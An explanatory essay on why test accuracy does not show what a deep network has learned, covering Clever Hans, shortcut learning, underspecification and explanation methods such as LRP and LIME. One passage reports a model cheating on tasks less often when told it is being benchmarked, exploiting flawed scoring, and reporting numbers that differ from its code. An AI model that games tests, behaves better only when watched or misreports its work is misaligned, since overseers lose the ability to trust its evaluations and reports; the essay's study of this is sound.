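# Why explanations of deep network decisions matter to users and businesses

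## What it means for a network to learn the right knowledge

A deep network is a computer model with many layers of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers using examples of a task, so no programmer writes the rule by which the network decides. Banks, hospitals and carmakers use such networks. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) build methods for showing people what led a network to an output. They argue for these methods largely because a network can give right answers for the wrong reasons. Their usual illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues.

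### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. By 1904 Hans was answering questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar, mostly by tapping a forefoot. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then spent the autumn testing the horse. In the tests he described in *Clever Hans* (1911), he varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When nobody present could see the numeral on a card, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of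 31 when the men had told each other their numbers. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

The cue was a head movement. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst wrote that the stop signal was "not obtained from the face of the questioner", who could even turn his back, although popular accounts say Hans read faces. Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. When Hans was asked to add 3 and 4, he tapped 14 times if Pfungst kept still until the fourteenth tap.

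Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the name "Clever Hans" for models that pass their tests by relying on cues that merely correlate with the right answer, such as an image classifier that recognised boats by the water around them. People who worry about such models tend to argue that users cannot be sure a model has learned the right knowledge without an explanation of its decisions, and that explanations improve products and services.

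The case of Clever Hans is better evidence that correct answers can mislead than that verifying what a network has learned requires explanations. Months of correct answers to new questions from new people had not shown what the horse had learned. Pfungst found the cue by changing the conditions, counting right answers and watching the questioners, without examining what went on inside the horse. If someone testing a network could do as well with carefully chosen tests and no explanation, the claim that verification requires explanations would be too strong.

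### How a network gets its rule

Suppose a company wants software that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A programmer could write rules by hand, for example that "horrible" counts against a film. With a deep network the work goes differently:

1. People label a large pile of reviews, say 50,000. The company sets 10,000 aside and trains on the other 40,000.
2. The network turns the words of a review into numbers and passes them through its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The last layer gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means favourable. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless.
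3. The training program compares the score with the human label and computes an error *E*, which is large when the two are far apart.
4. For every weight *w*, the program works out how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way: *w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size.
5. The program repeats this over the 40,000 reviews, many times, until the error stops falling usefully.

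Training adjusts the weights only to lower the error, so the network learns to use any pattern in the words that does this, whether or not a film critic would call it a reason. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of other surveys, distinguishes between what a system "is designed for" and "what it was trained for". The company designed its sorter to recognise opinions, but trained it to have a low error on 40,000 particular reviews.

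The rule a network learns is spread across all its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, noted that networks with millions of weights were already common, and that nobody can predict how the design and the training procedure will interact. A person can follow the yes-or-no tests in a decision tree and see why it gave its answer, but following a deep network's calculations doesn't provide that explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) rightly calls learning without hand-coded knowledge of the task a breakthrough, but this kind of learning also leaves no written rule to consult.

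To measure test accuracy, the company runs the network on the 10,000 reviews it set aside and divides the number of correct answers by the total. If the network gets 9,300 right, its test accuracy is 93%. Setting reviews aside helps detect a network that has merely memorised its training examples. But the 10,000 came from the same collection as the 40,000 training reviews, and test accuracy doesn't show which words the network used.

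### Right knowledge, shortcuts and faithful explanations

Five terms recur in arguments about both claims. The examples continue with the review sorter.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right knowledge | A decision rule resting on evidence that stays tied to the correct answer wherever the model will be used | "Horrible" counts against a film |
| Shortcut | A rule that works on the training and test data but rests on a cue that can come apart from the correct answer | The name of a much-praised actor counts in a film's favour |
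| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use | The company starts using the sorter on hotel reviews |
| Explanation | An account, in a form people can use, of what led a model to an output | A review with the words that raised the score highlighted |
| Faithful | Said of an explanation that describes what the model did, whether or not it sounds plausible | The highlighting covers the actor's name, and the name did raise the score |

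Whether a network has learned the right knowledge depends on what it will be used for. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's steering, so a rule that is right for film reviews can be wrong for car reviews. Anyone who certifies a model therefore has to specify the use it is certified for. "Knowledge" here is shorthand for a decision rule, and implies nothing about whether a network understands films.

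Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) accept any information that helps a user understand the model's decisions and communicate them to others. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define explainability relative to an audience, since details that clarify a model for an engineer may mean nothing to a patient. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) say an explanation should be both an accurate stand-in for the model and comprehensible to people.

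Readers can tell whether they understand an explanation, but usually not whether it is accurate. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision whose explanation cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. A rejected applicant would find this false explanation reasonable. Networks that write out their own reasons have the same problem. Camburu showed that such a network can give contradictory reasons, such as that a picture contains a dog and that the same picture contains no dog. When this happens, either the stated reasons misdescribe the model or the model's rule is flawed, and a reader cannot tell which from the text.

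A common measure of an explanation's accuracy is fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues define by how closely a simpler, readable model imitates the original's outputs. A simpler model can have high fidelity even if it produces those outputs for different reasons. For example, if a much-praised actor appears only in films that reviewers call "superb", a simpler model that counts the word "superb" will agree with a network that counts the actor's name.

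### One decision, or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single output, such as why a particular review scored 0.9, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as which words it relies on across all reviews. The difference matters for the verification claim because that claim is about what the model has learned in general.

Local explanations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One highlighted actor's name is enough to suggest a fault, if the highlighting is faithful, and Samek and Müller note that in an extreme case a single test image can expose a misbehaving classifier. But even a hundred sensible explanations don't show what the network will do with the next review. Global explanations address that gap. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes the usual approach for an opaque model, which is to train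 a simple model to mimic it and then interpret the simple one. This gives an approximate overview, which may leave out the odd cases that a tester is looking for.

Another option is to use a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, a short list of if-then rules or a linear model, which adds up weighted factors. These models are readable only if they stay small; Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that a person cannot work through a rule-based system with too many rules. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to the model. With a deep network, a second procedure normally produces the explanation after training, and that procedure can be wrong. Developers often choose opaque models because they score better or take less manual preparation, but Liao and Varshney note that readable models can match them in many settings, especially where the data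 come in well-organised tables with meaningful columns. A bank scoring loans, for example, may not need a deep network. Readable models are much less attractive for photographs and free text.

### Who wants an explanation

"Users" in the verification claim could mean several different groups of people. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) adopts a division into developers, deployers, users and affected parties, and *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses a version that adds regulators. With a loan model, for example, the developer is the software firm that builds it, the deployer is the bank that buys it, the user is the loan officer who consults it, and the affected party is the applicant.

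Developers can do the most with an explanation. If they find a shortcut, they can correct the training data and retrain the network. They therefore want all the available detail, including the evidence that counted against the output.

The bank, as a business customer, cannot repair the model, but it can refuse to buy it or limit where it runs. According to *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), business owners depend on explanations to determine whether a model meets users' expectations, complies with regulations and delivers business value. The 2018 chapter by Ras and colleagues adds the liability question of how far the owner can trace a malfunction to the network rather than to the software around it.

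The loan officer is the professional user, and has to accept or override one recommendation, often quickly. The explanation a user needs changes over time. In an example from Liao and Varshney, a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when starting to use it, and later wants its reasoning about a particular patient.

A loan applicant usually sees only the decision on their own application. The most useful explanation for them may be a counterfactual, which gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that $200 more income would have secured the loan. This explanation is practical and gives the applicant something to contest, but it does almost nothing to establish whether the model has learned the right knowledge.

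Users ask about more than the reasons for a decision. Liao and Varshney report on interviews with 20 designers, which produced more than 50 questions that users ask about AI products. Some concern the training data or the system's performance, which an explanation of a decision doesn't cover. This evidence is second-hand, since the designers were relaying users' questions, but it suggests that part of the demand for explanations is a demand for ordinary product information.

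The groups' interests can also conflict. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations, including winning acceptance for a system and revealing errors in its reasoning. An explanation that reassures a bank about a faulty model helps the seller win acceptance but works against the bank's interest in finding the fault. Samek and Müller acknowledge that a patient with no medical knowledge may be unable to verify anything, and that explanations still "usually make us feel better". That reassurance may have some value to a customer even when it doesn't help them check the decision.

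### Who made the claims

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a widely used explanation method, proposed that people inspect explanations in addition to accuracy scores, and warned that users will not use a model they do not trust. Samek, Wiegand and Müller made a stronger claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They wrote that in self-driving cars, reliance on "the right features must be guaranteed", and that explainable models are a prerequisite for that guarantee.

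Later surveys repeated both claims. Guidotti and colleagues asked how companies can trust their products "without understanding and validating the underlying rationale", and called explanation technologies "an immense help" in creating safer, more trustworthy products. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) described satisfactory explanations as crucial to winning over "a skeptical populace". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that interpretability can act as insurance that "only meaningful variables infer the output", and so guarantee that the model's reasoning rests on true causal relationships.

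That last claim is too strong because, according to the same survey, a model finds only correlations in its data, and proving a cause takes wide prior knowledge. A faithful explanation can show that the review sorter used an actor's name, but somebody who knows about films still has to recognise that the name is a bad reason.

Another survey from that time, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), disagrees. It argues that explanations are not necessary for properties such as reliability and cannot guarantee them, and that their benefits "still need to be proven in practice". Some recent papers also make a milder claim about verification. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) urges extreme caution with unexplained models in safety and compliance work, because verifying them depends "at least in part" on statistical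 behaviour. Doctors prescribe some medicines on much the same basis, so it is unclear how much an explanation would add.

### What could settle the matter

Six kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Theory can show whether a high test score is ever enough to rule out a shortcut. Case reports can establish that real networks with good scores used the wrong evidence, and how someone found out, but not how often this happens. Researchers can test an explanation method by training a known shortcut or hidden behaviour into a network and checking whether the method reveals it. Experiments with people test whether those who see an explanation judge the model any better. The most direct evidence on the product claim comes from deployed products, where a company can compare results with and without explanations. Surveys and laws record what customers, organisations and legislators ask for, but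 these groups may ask for explanations whether or not the explanations work.

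## Why good test results do not show what a model has learned

The argument that a high test accuracy does not rule out a shortcut has three premises:

1. Many different rules fit the same training data.
2. Training settles on one of these rules for reasons unrelated to what the model is for.
3. The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a cue that happened to work in training also works in the test.

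If all three hold, a high score doesn't show which rule the network has learned. Two papers gave this argument its usual form. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traced many separate failures of deep networks to shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks trained in the same way on the same data can score alike but behave differently elsewhere. Both papers mainly recommended better tests. Concluding that people need explanations requires a further step in the argument.

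### Many rules fit the same data

Even a model with two adjustable numbers can have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, in which *β* is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference, not *β* or *D* separately.

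If infections grow at 0.2 a day, a disease with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 5 fits the counts, and so does one with *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10. In the model, the five-day disease peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the ten-day disease with about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that gave peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair the fitting program returned depended on its starting value of *D*.

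Deep networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, which leaves far more room for different models to fit the same data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same test performance. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called a version of this problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. If *R*(*h*) is the error of a model *h* and *R*\* is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can reach, the Rashomon set contains every *h* with *R*(*h*) ≤ *R*\* + *ε*, for some small tolerance *ε*.

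A large Rashomon set is harmless if its members always give the same answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, therefore distinguishes a large Rashomon set from underspecification, in which some members give different outputs once the data come from a changed environment. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) similarly argues that, in models of financial data, the choice of training algorithm can change which function a network learns without changing the error. It recommends treating a benchmark score as "necessary but not sufficient".

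### How training picks one

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways, using the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the objects in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by location.

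The network's design had a lot to do with this, because each pixel had its own weights, which made location easy to use. According to the same paper, a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The paper also lists other influences on which rule a network learns. The usual error measure encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual training algorithms favour simple functions. Engineers mostly make these choices because they help training work well. As a result, a network can learn a simple cue such as location instead of the one they intended, and more data from the same source rarely removes that cue.

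Chance also affects what a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the same photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

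The copies' accuracy varied much less under other changes. The standard deviation was 0.3 points on brightened photos and 0.2 on photos of objects in unusual positions and settings. A larger classifier, which had first trained on a far bigger collection, was more accurate on all of these tests, but its copies still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 on low-contrast photos.

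Pixelated photos show that the copies differ, but not which cues they use. Another experiment in the paper measured reliance on a particular shortcut. The researchers produced 100 versions of a language model that works out which noun a pronoun refers to, again varying only the seeds. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the test. The researchers then used sentences that pair a profession with another person, where the wording settles the answer and the pronoun's gender should be irrelevant. The correlation between each model's answers and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The seeds had influenced how much a model relied on a stereotype, but this difference was not visible in the test scores.

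In other cases the shortcut raises the score, so any well-trained network will learn it. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, since changing the seed won't help and the developer needs different data. Developers can roughly tell which problem they have by retraining the network with different seeds. If every copy fails in the same way, the problem is probably in the data. If only some copies fail, the data fit more than one solution.

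### Two rules with one score

A calculation shows how much a test score can hide. Imagine a test set of 1,000 photos, half of which show horses. One network judges by shape, and is right on 95% of the photos with horses and 95% of those without. Another network looks for a small tag that one photographer prints in the corner of every picture. This photographer mostly takes pictures of horses, so the tag appears on 475 of the horse photos and only 25 of the others. The tag network is therefore also right on 95% of each class. If the two networks' errors are independent, the expected numbers of photos are:

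| | Tag network right | Tag network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape network right | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| Shape network wrong | 47.5 | 2.5 |

Both networks score 95% on the 1,000 test photos. They disagree on about 95 photos, and each is right on half of those, so comparing their answers with the correct labels gives no reason to prefer either network. A larger test set from the same source would only measure the same 95% more precisely. A network that used both cues would be no more accurate, because it would have to guess wherever they conflicted. On average, it would be right on 902.5 photos where the cues agree and 47.5 where they conflict, which is the same total of 950.

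Now suppose a company runs both networks on untagged photos by other people. The shape network still scores 95%. The tag network outputs "no horse" every time and scores 50%, because half the photos have no horse.

The original test set contained enough evidence to tell the networks apart. In 50 of its photos the tag is misleading, because 25 show horses without a tag and 25 show other subjects with one. The tag network gets all 50 wrong, while the shape network gets about 47 or 48 right. The overall average hides this difference, and someone has to think of sorting the photos by tag to see it.

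Geirhos and colleagues wrote that tests on data from the same source cannot distinguish between such rules. This is true of their stars and moons, where location always matched the category, but it is too strong for cues that sometimes fail, as many real cues do. If the tag appeared on every horse photo and no others, the company would need photos from elsewhere, or copies of its own with the tag edited out, to tell the rules apart.

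Very few extra photos could be enough. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test, meaning a test on inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness, that can decide between two models that agree on the data so far. One photo of an untagged horse is almost enough to tell the two horse networks apart, because the tag network will certainly miss the horse and the shape network has a 95% chance of recognising it. But this kind of theory needs two candidate rules to compare, and a company that has never thought about tags has only one.

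### Whether newer models escape the problem

The experiments from 2020 used small models by today's standards, but recent models that can prove hard theorems still seem to have such problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all the variants in a group correctly across repeated attempts. Kelly and colleagues report that the same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

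Much of that drop would occur even if errors fell at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so the drop isn't evidence of a shortcut. The pattern of errors is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions included an image, and extra reasoning helped much less on image questions than on text questions. An average of 97% can hide a weakness in one ability, much as the 95% figure hid the tag.

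The figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, and also selected for questions where a failure would look absurd. Still, asking close variants of one question is a good way to look for a shortcut, because a change that shouldn't affect the answer may remove the cue the shortcut relies on.

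Recent language models can often recognise when they are being tested, a difficulty that the image classifiers of 2020 did not raise. The signs of a test can then work like the photographer's tag. As long as the tests contain those signs, a model that behaves well only when it detects them will get the same score as a model that behaves well everywhere.

Some early evidence of this comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), who gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a few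 days' work on one task, using a line chosen because it seemed especially telling, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The model's own account was unreliable, since it sometimes reported numbers that differed from those in its code.

A larger study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The line that peralice added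 also named what the benchmark measured, which may be part of why it had an effect.

A test can make a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists models' awareness of tests alongside external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real use. Stress tests don't avoid this problem, because their unusual inputs may be easier to recognise as a test than ordinary ones.

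### Whether better tests would be enough

A bad test might only show the need for a better one. Pfungst found out what Clever Hans had learned by changing the conditions of the test. Many researchers, however, infer directly from the weakness of test scores that explanations are needed. Camburu, for instance, points out that seemingly accurate networks can rely on accidental patterns in their data, and concludes that "we must have human-intelligible explanations" if such systems are to win public trust and be fair.

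In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends testing by comparing networks with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of its mechanism, because they have evidence that the drugs work. London adds that medicine's explanations have a poor record, since treatments that made sense in theory have turned out to be useless or harmful in trials. He wants developers to validate a system carefully for a particular use, and he objects to sacrificing accuracy for an explanation.

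Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people value explanations of models mostly as a means to other ends, which they can often reach in other ways. For example, someone who wants to know whether a lending model discriminates can compare its decisions across groups and examine its training data. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. They list four sources of evidence for reliability: formal checks against requirements and data, tests of whether results survive changes in assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They treat whether the doctor should act on the output as a separate ethical question.

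This is a strong case, and it defeats the claim that only an explanation can justify relying on a model. The comparison with medicines has limits, though. Every tablet of aspirin contains the same molecule, so a trial of one batch tells doctors about the next. Retraining a network can produce a different rule with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A trial of one copy would therefore not vouch for its replacement. (The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers' statistical check suggests that the difference in sample size doesn't explain the extra variation.)

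Aspirin also has a record covering millions of varied patients, which a new network lacks. A trial of the network at three hospitals would reflect any peculiarities of those hospitals.

### Tests for cues that nobody suspects

A better defense of explanations is that you have to suspect a cue before you can test for it. How strong this defense is depends on the test. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, and each would work differently on the horse networks.

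Stratified and contrastive tests can reveal that a network relies on a tag in the photos, but only if someone already suspects the tag. A stratified test splits the existing test set into groups and compares the scores, so someone would have to split the photos by tag. A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes, so someone would have to think of erasing the tag.

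A shifted test uses data from a different source, and testers don't need to suspect a particular fault beforehand. A company that tests its networks on other photographers' pictures will see the tag network fail, even if nobody there has heard of the tags. Testing the eye-disease network with a new camera worked in the same way, because the researchers didn't have to know what about the new camera's images would matter. Researchers found some of the best-known faults in real networks by testing the networks on data from elsewhere.

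Testing on data from another source exposes a cue only if the cue is missing or different there. If every picture agency tagged its horse photos, a network that relies on the tag would still pass. A low score also doesn't identify the cue, which the developer needs to know to repair the model. And a company may not have any data on which the cue fails, since the failure may first appear with next year's customers.

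People are bad at guessing which cues to check. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. After a long investigation, the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. An experimenter who thinks of the task as seeing colours will check the lighting before the smell. The cues that networks use can be even harder to guess, since some are fine patterns that are almost invisible to people.

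Explanations could help most here. If a heat map highlighted the corner of a horse photo, the developer would know to test for tags. Developers would use explanations to choose what to test, then use the test to determine whether the network relies on it. This is a more modest role than the verification claim gives explanations. Experiments with planted faults can show whether explanation methods do reveal cues that nobody suspected.

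Contrastive testing and attribution also overlap. Suppose a developer covers each part of a photo in turn and records how the score changes. Each comparison is a contrastive test, and together the results form an attribution, an explanation that shows how much each part of the input contributed. The developer doesn't need to suspect a particular part in advance, because the procedure tests them all. It works less well when the cue is spread over the whole picture, like a slight colour cast from one camera.

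Underspecification is also a problem for explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and another training run could give an equally accurate model that works differently inside. This is acceptable for a bank that only wants to check the model it is about to use, though it will need a new explanation after each retraining. The problem is worse for a scientist who hopes to learn about the world from a model's explanation, because an equally good model might support a different conclusion.

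A large Rashomon set may also contain a model that people can read. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise, such as chance events that no model can predict, leads to many equally good models, and that some of these are likely to be both simple and accurate. This may be why readable models can match deep networks at predicting loan repayment, which depends partly on luck, but are less useful for identifying what is in a photograph, where the image usually contains enough information to tell.

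Readable models can still be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genes. Each version used different genetic variants to represent groups of closely related ones. All did about equally well on British test data, but their scores on that data barely predicted how well they would do on people from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135). Anyone could have read the models' weights, but the weights would not have shown which variants were causes and which merely occurred alongside them.

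### Knowledge that experts do not have

People usually check an explanation by comparing it with what experts believe. The horse network's shape rule looks right because people also recognise horses by shape. But a network may be useful because it has learned something experts missed, and Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine people may want a model that improves on human performance. If we defined right knowledge as agreement with experts, we would count every such discovery as a fault.

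AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that strong players did not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that a position can contain more or less of it. To find candidates, they looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from weaker alternatives. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. They counted a concept as teachable if a weaker version of the program got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in positions it had not seen after training on examples of the concept,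 and as new if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying. Four players is a small sample, and practice may account for some of the improvement. The puzzles also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so they don't show that the players would win more games. Even so, the result suggests that a network's knowledge can be right even if experts don't already share it. A grandmaster asked to approve AlphaZero's reasons before studying its moves might have rejected some of the good ones.

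Right knowledge, as defined earlier, does not require agreement with experts, which leaves room for such discoveries but makes them harder to check. When an explanation shows a network using a cue that no expert recognises, the cue may be a discovery or a shortcut, and the explanation cannot show which it is. In chess, people can test the cue by playing the positions out and seeing who wins. A hospital whose network relies on an unfamiliar pattern in a scan would need data from other hospitals, and probably a trial, to test it.

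## How explanations of a network's decisions are produced

An explanation can point to a cue that nobody suspected only if it describes what the network did, and that depends on how a program produced it. The simplest attribution method, covering each part of an input in turn, is called occlusion. If *f*(*x*) is the output for an input *x*, part *i* gets the score

*R*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *i*)

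For a photo, the program usually covers square patches, which gives a coarse heat map. Occlusion works on any network, including one that a customer can only query over the internet, but it is slow and misses duplicated evidence. Suppose a photographer prints a tag in two corners of a picture, and either tag is enough to make the network output "horse". Covering either tag alone doesn't change the output, so both tags get a score of zero. Other methods try to fix one or both of these problems.

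### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one pass backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. The program first runs the network as usual and stores the activation of every neuron, which is the number that unit passes to the next layer. It then treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards. A neuron *k* with relevance *R*ₖ passes each input neuron *i* the amount

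*R*ᵢ←ₖ = *R*ₖ · *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, *w*ᵢₖ is the weight connecting it to *k*, and the sum covers all the inputs to *k*. Each input therefore receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. For a neuron with three inputs and a relevance of 0.8, the calculation is:

| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
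| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 4 | 0.8 |

The third input gets negative relevance because it counteracted the other two. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above, and the program repeats this step until it reaches the pixels. The usual result is a heat map that shows evidence for the output in red and evidence against it in blue.

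LRP is fast. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports 204 LRP explanations a second for an older image network, compared with 2.4 by occlusion. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, but speed is easy to check. But to use LRP, someone needs access to the inside of the network and has to choose a rule for each kind of layer.

The basic rule produces very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −4.9, the total would be 0.1, and the three inputs would receive 30, 20 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. Engineers therefore add a small number to the denominator or use a variant that favours positive contributions. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, chiefly that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. They acknowledged that different algorithms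 can satisfy these constraints and give different results, so a decision can have more than one LRP explanation.

The original rules also don't suit transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For each word, a transformer calculates how much attention to give to every other word. These attention weights change with the input, which breaks the conservation of relevance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two repairs, either holding the attention weights fixed during the backward pass or passing relevance through the calculation that produced them. LRP is still in use with such repairs, for example in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies it to models that handle both text and images. Displaying the attention weights would be easier, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points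 out that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't need access to the inside of a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced the procedure, which imitates the network near one input with a much simpler model:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
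2. Make several thousand copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the network on every copy *z* and record the output *f*(*z*).
4. Give each copy a weight *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. Copies close to the original count most.
5. Fit a linear model *g*, limited to a small number of parts, by minimising Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

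The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. For a model that diagnoses flu, they might be shown as a bar chart in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counts against it. With 5,000 copies, producing one explanation took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about 10 minutes for a large image network of the time.

LIME can only give reasons in terms of the parts someone chose in step 1. If a network labels sepia photos as "retro", no selection of patches can express that reason, because the colour is everywhere. The explanation also depends on the width *σ*. Suppose a loan score rises with income up to $40,000 and is flat above that. For an applicant who earns $39,000, income looks very important in a narrow neighbourhood and much less important in a wide one. Because the copies are random, a second run can also give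 a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this among several sources of uncertainty.

### Shapley values

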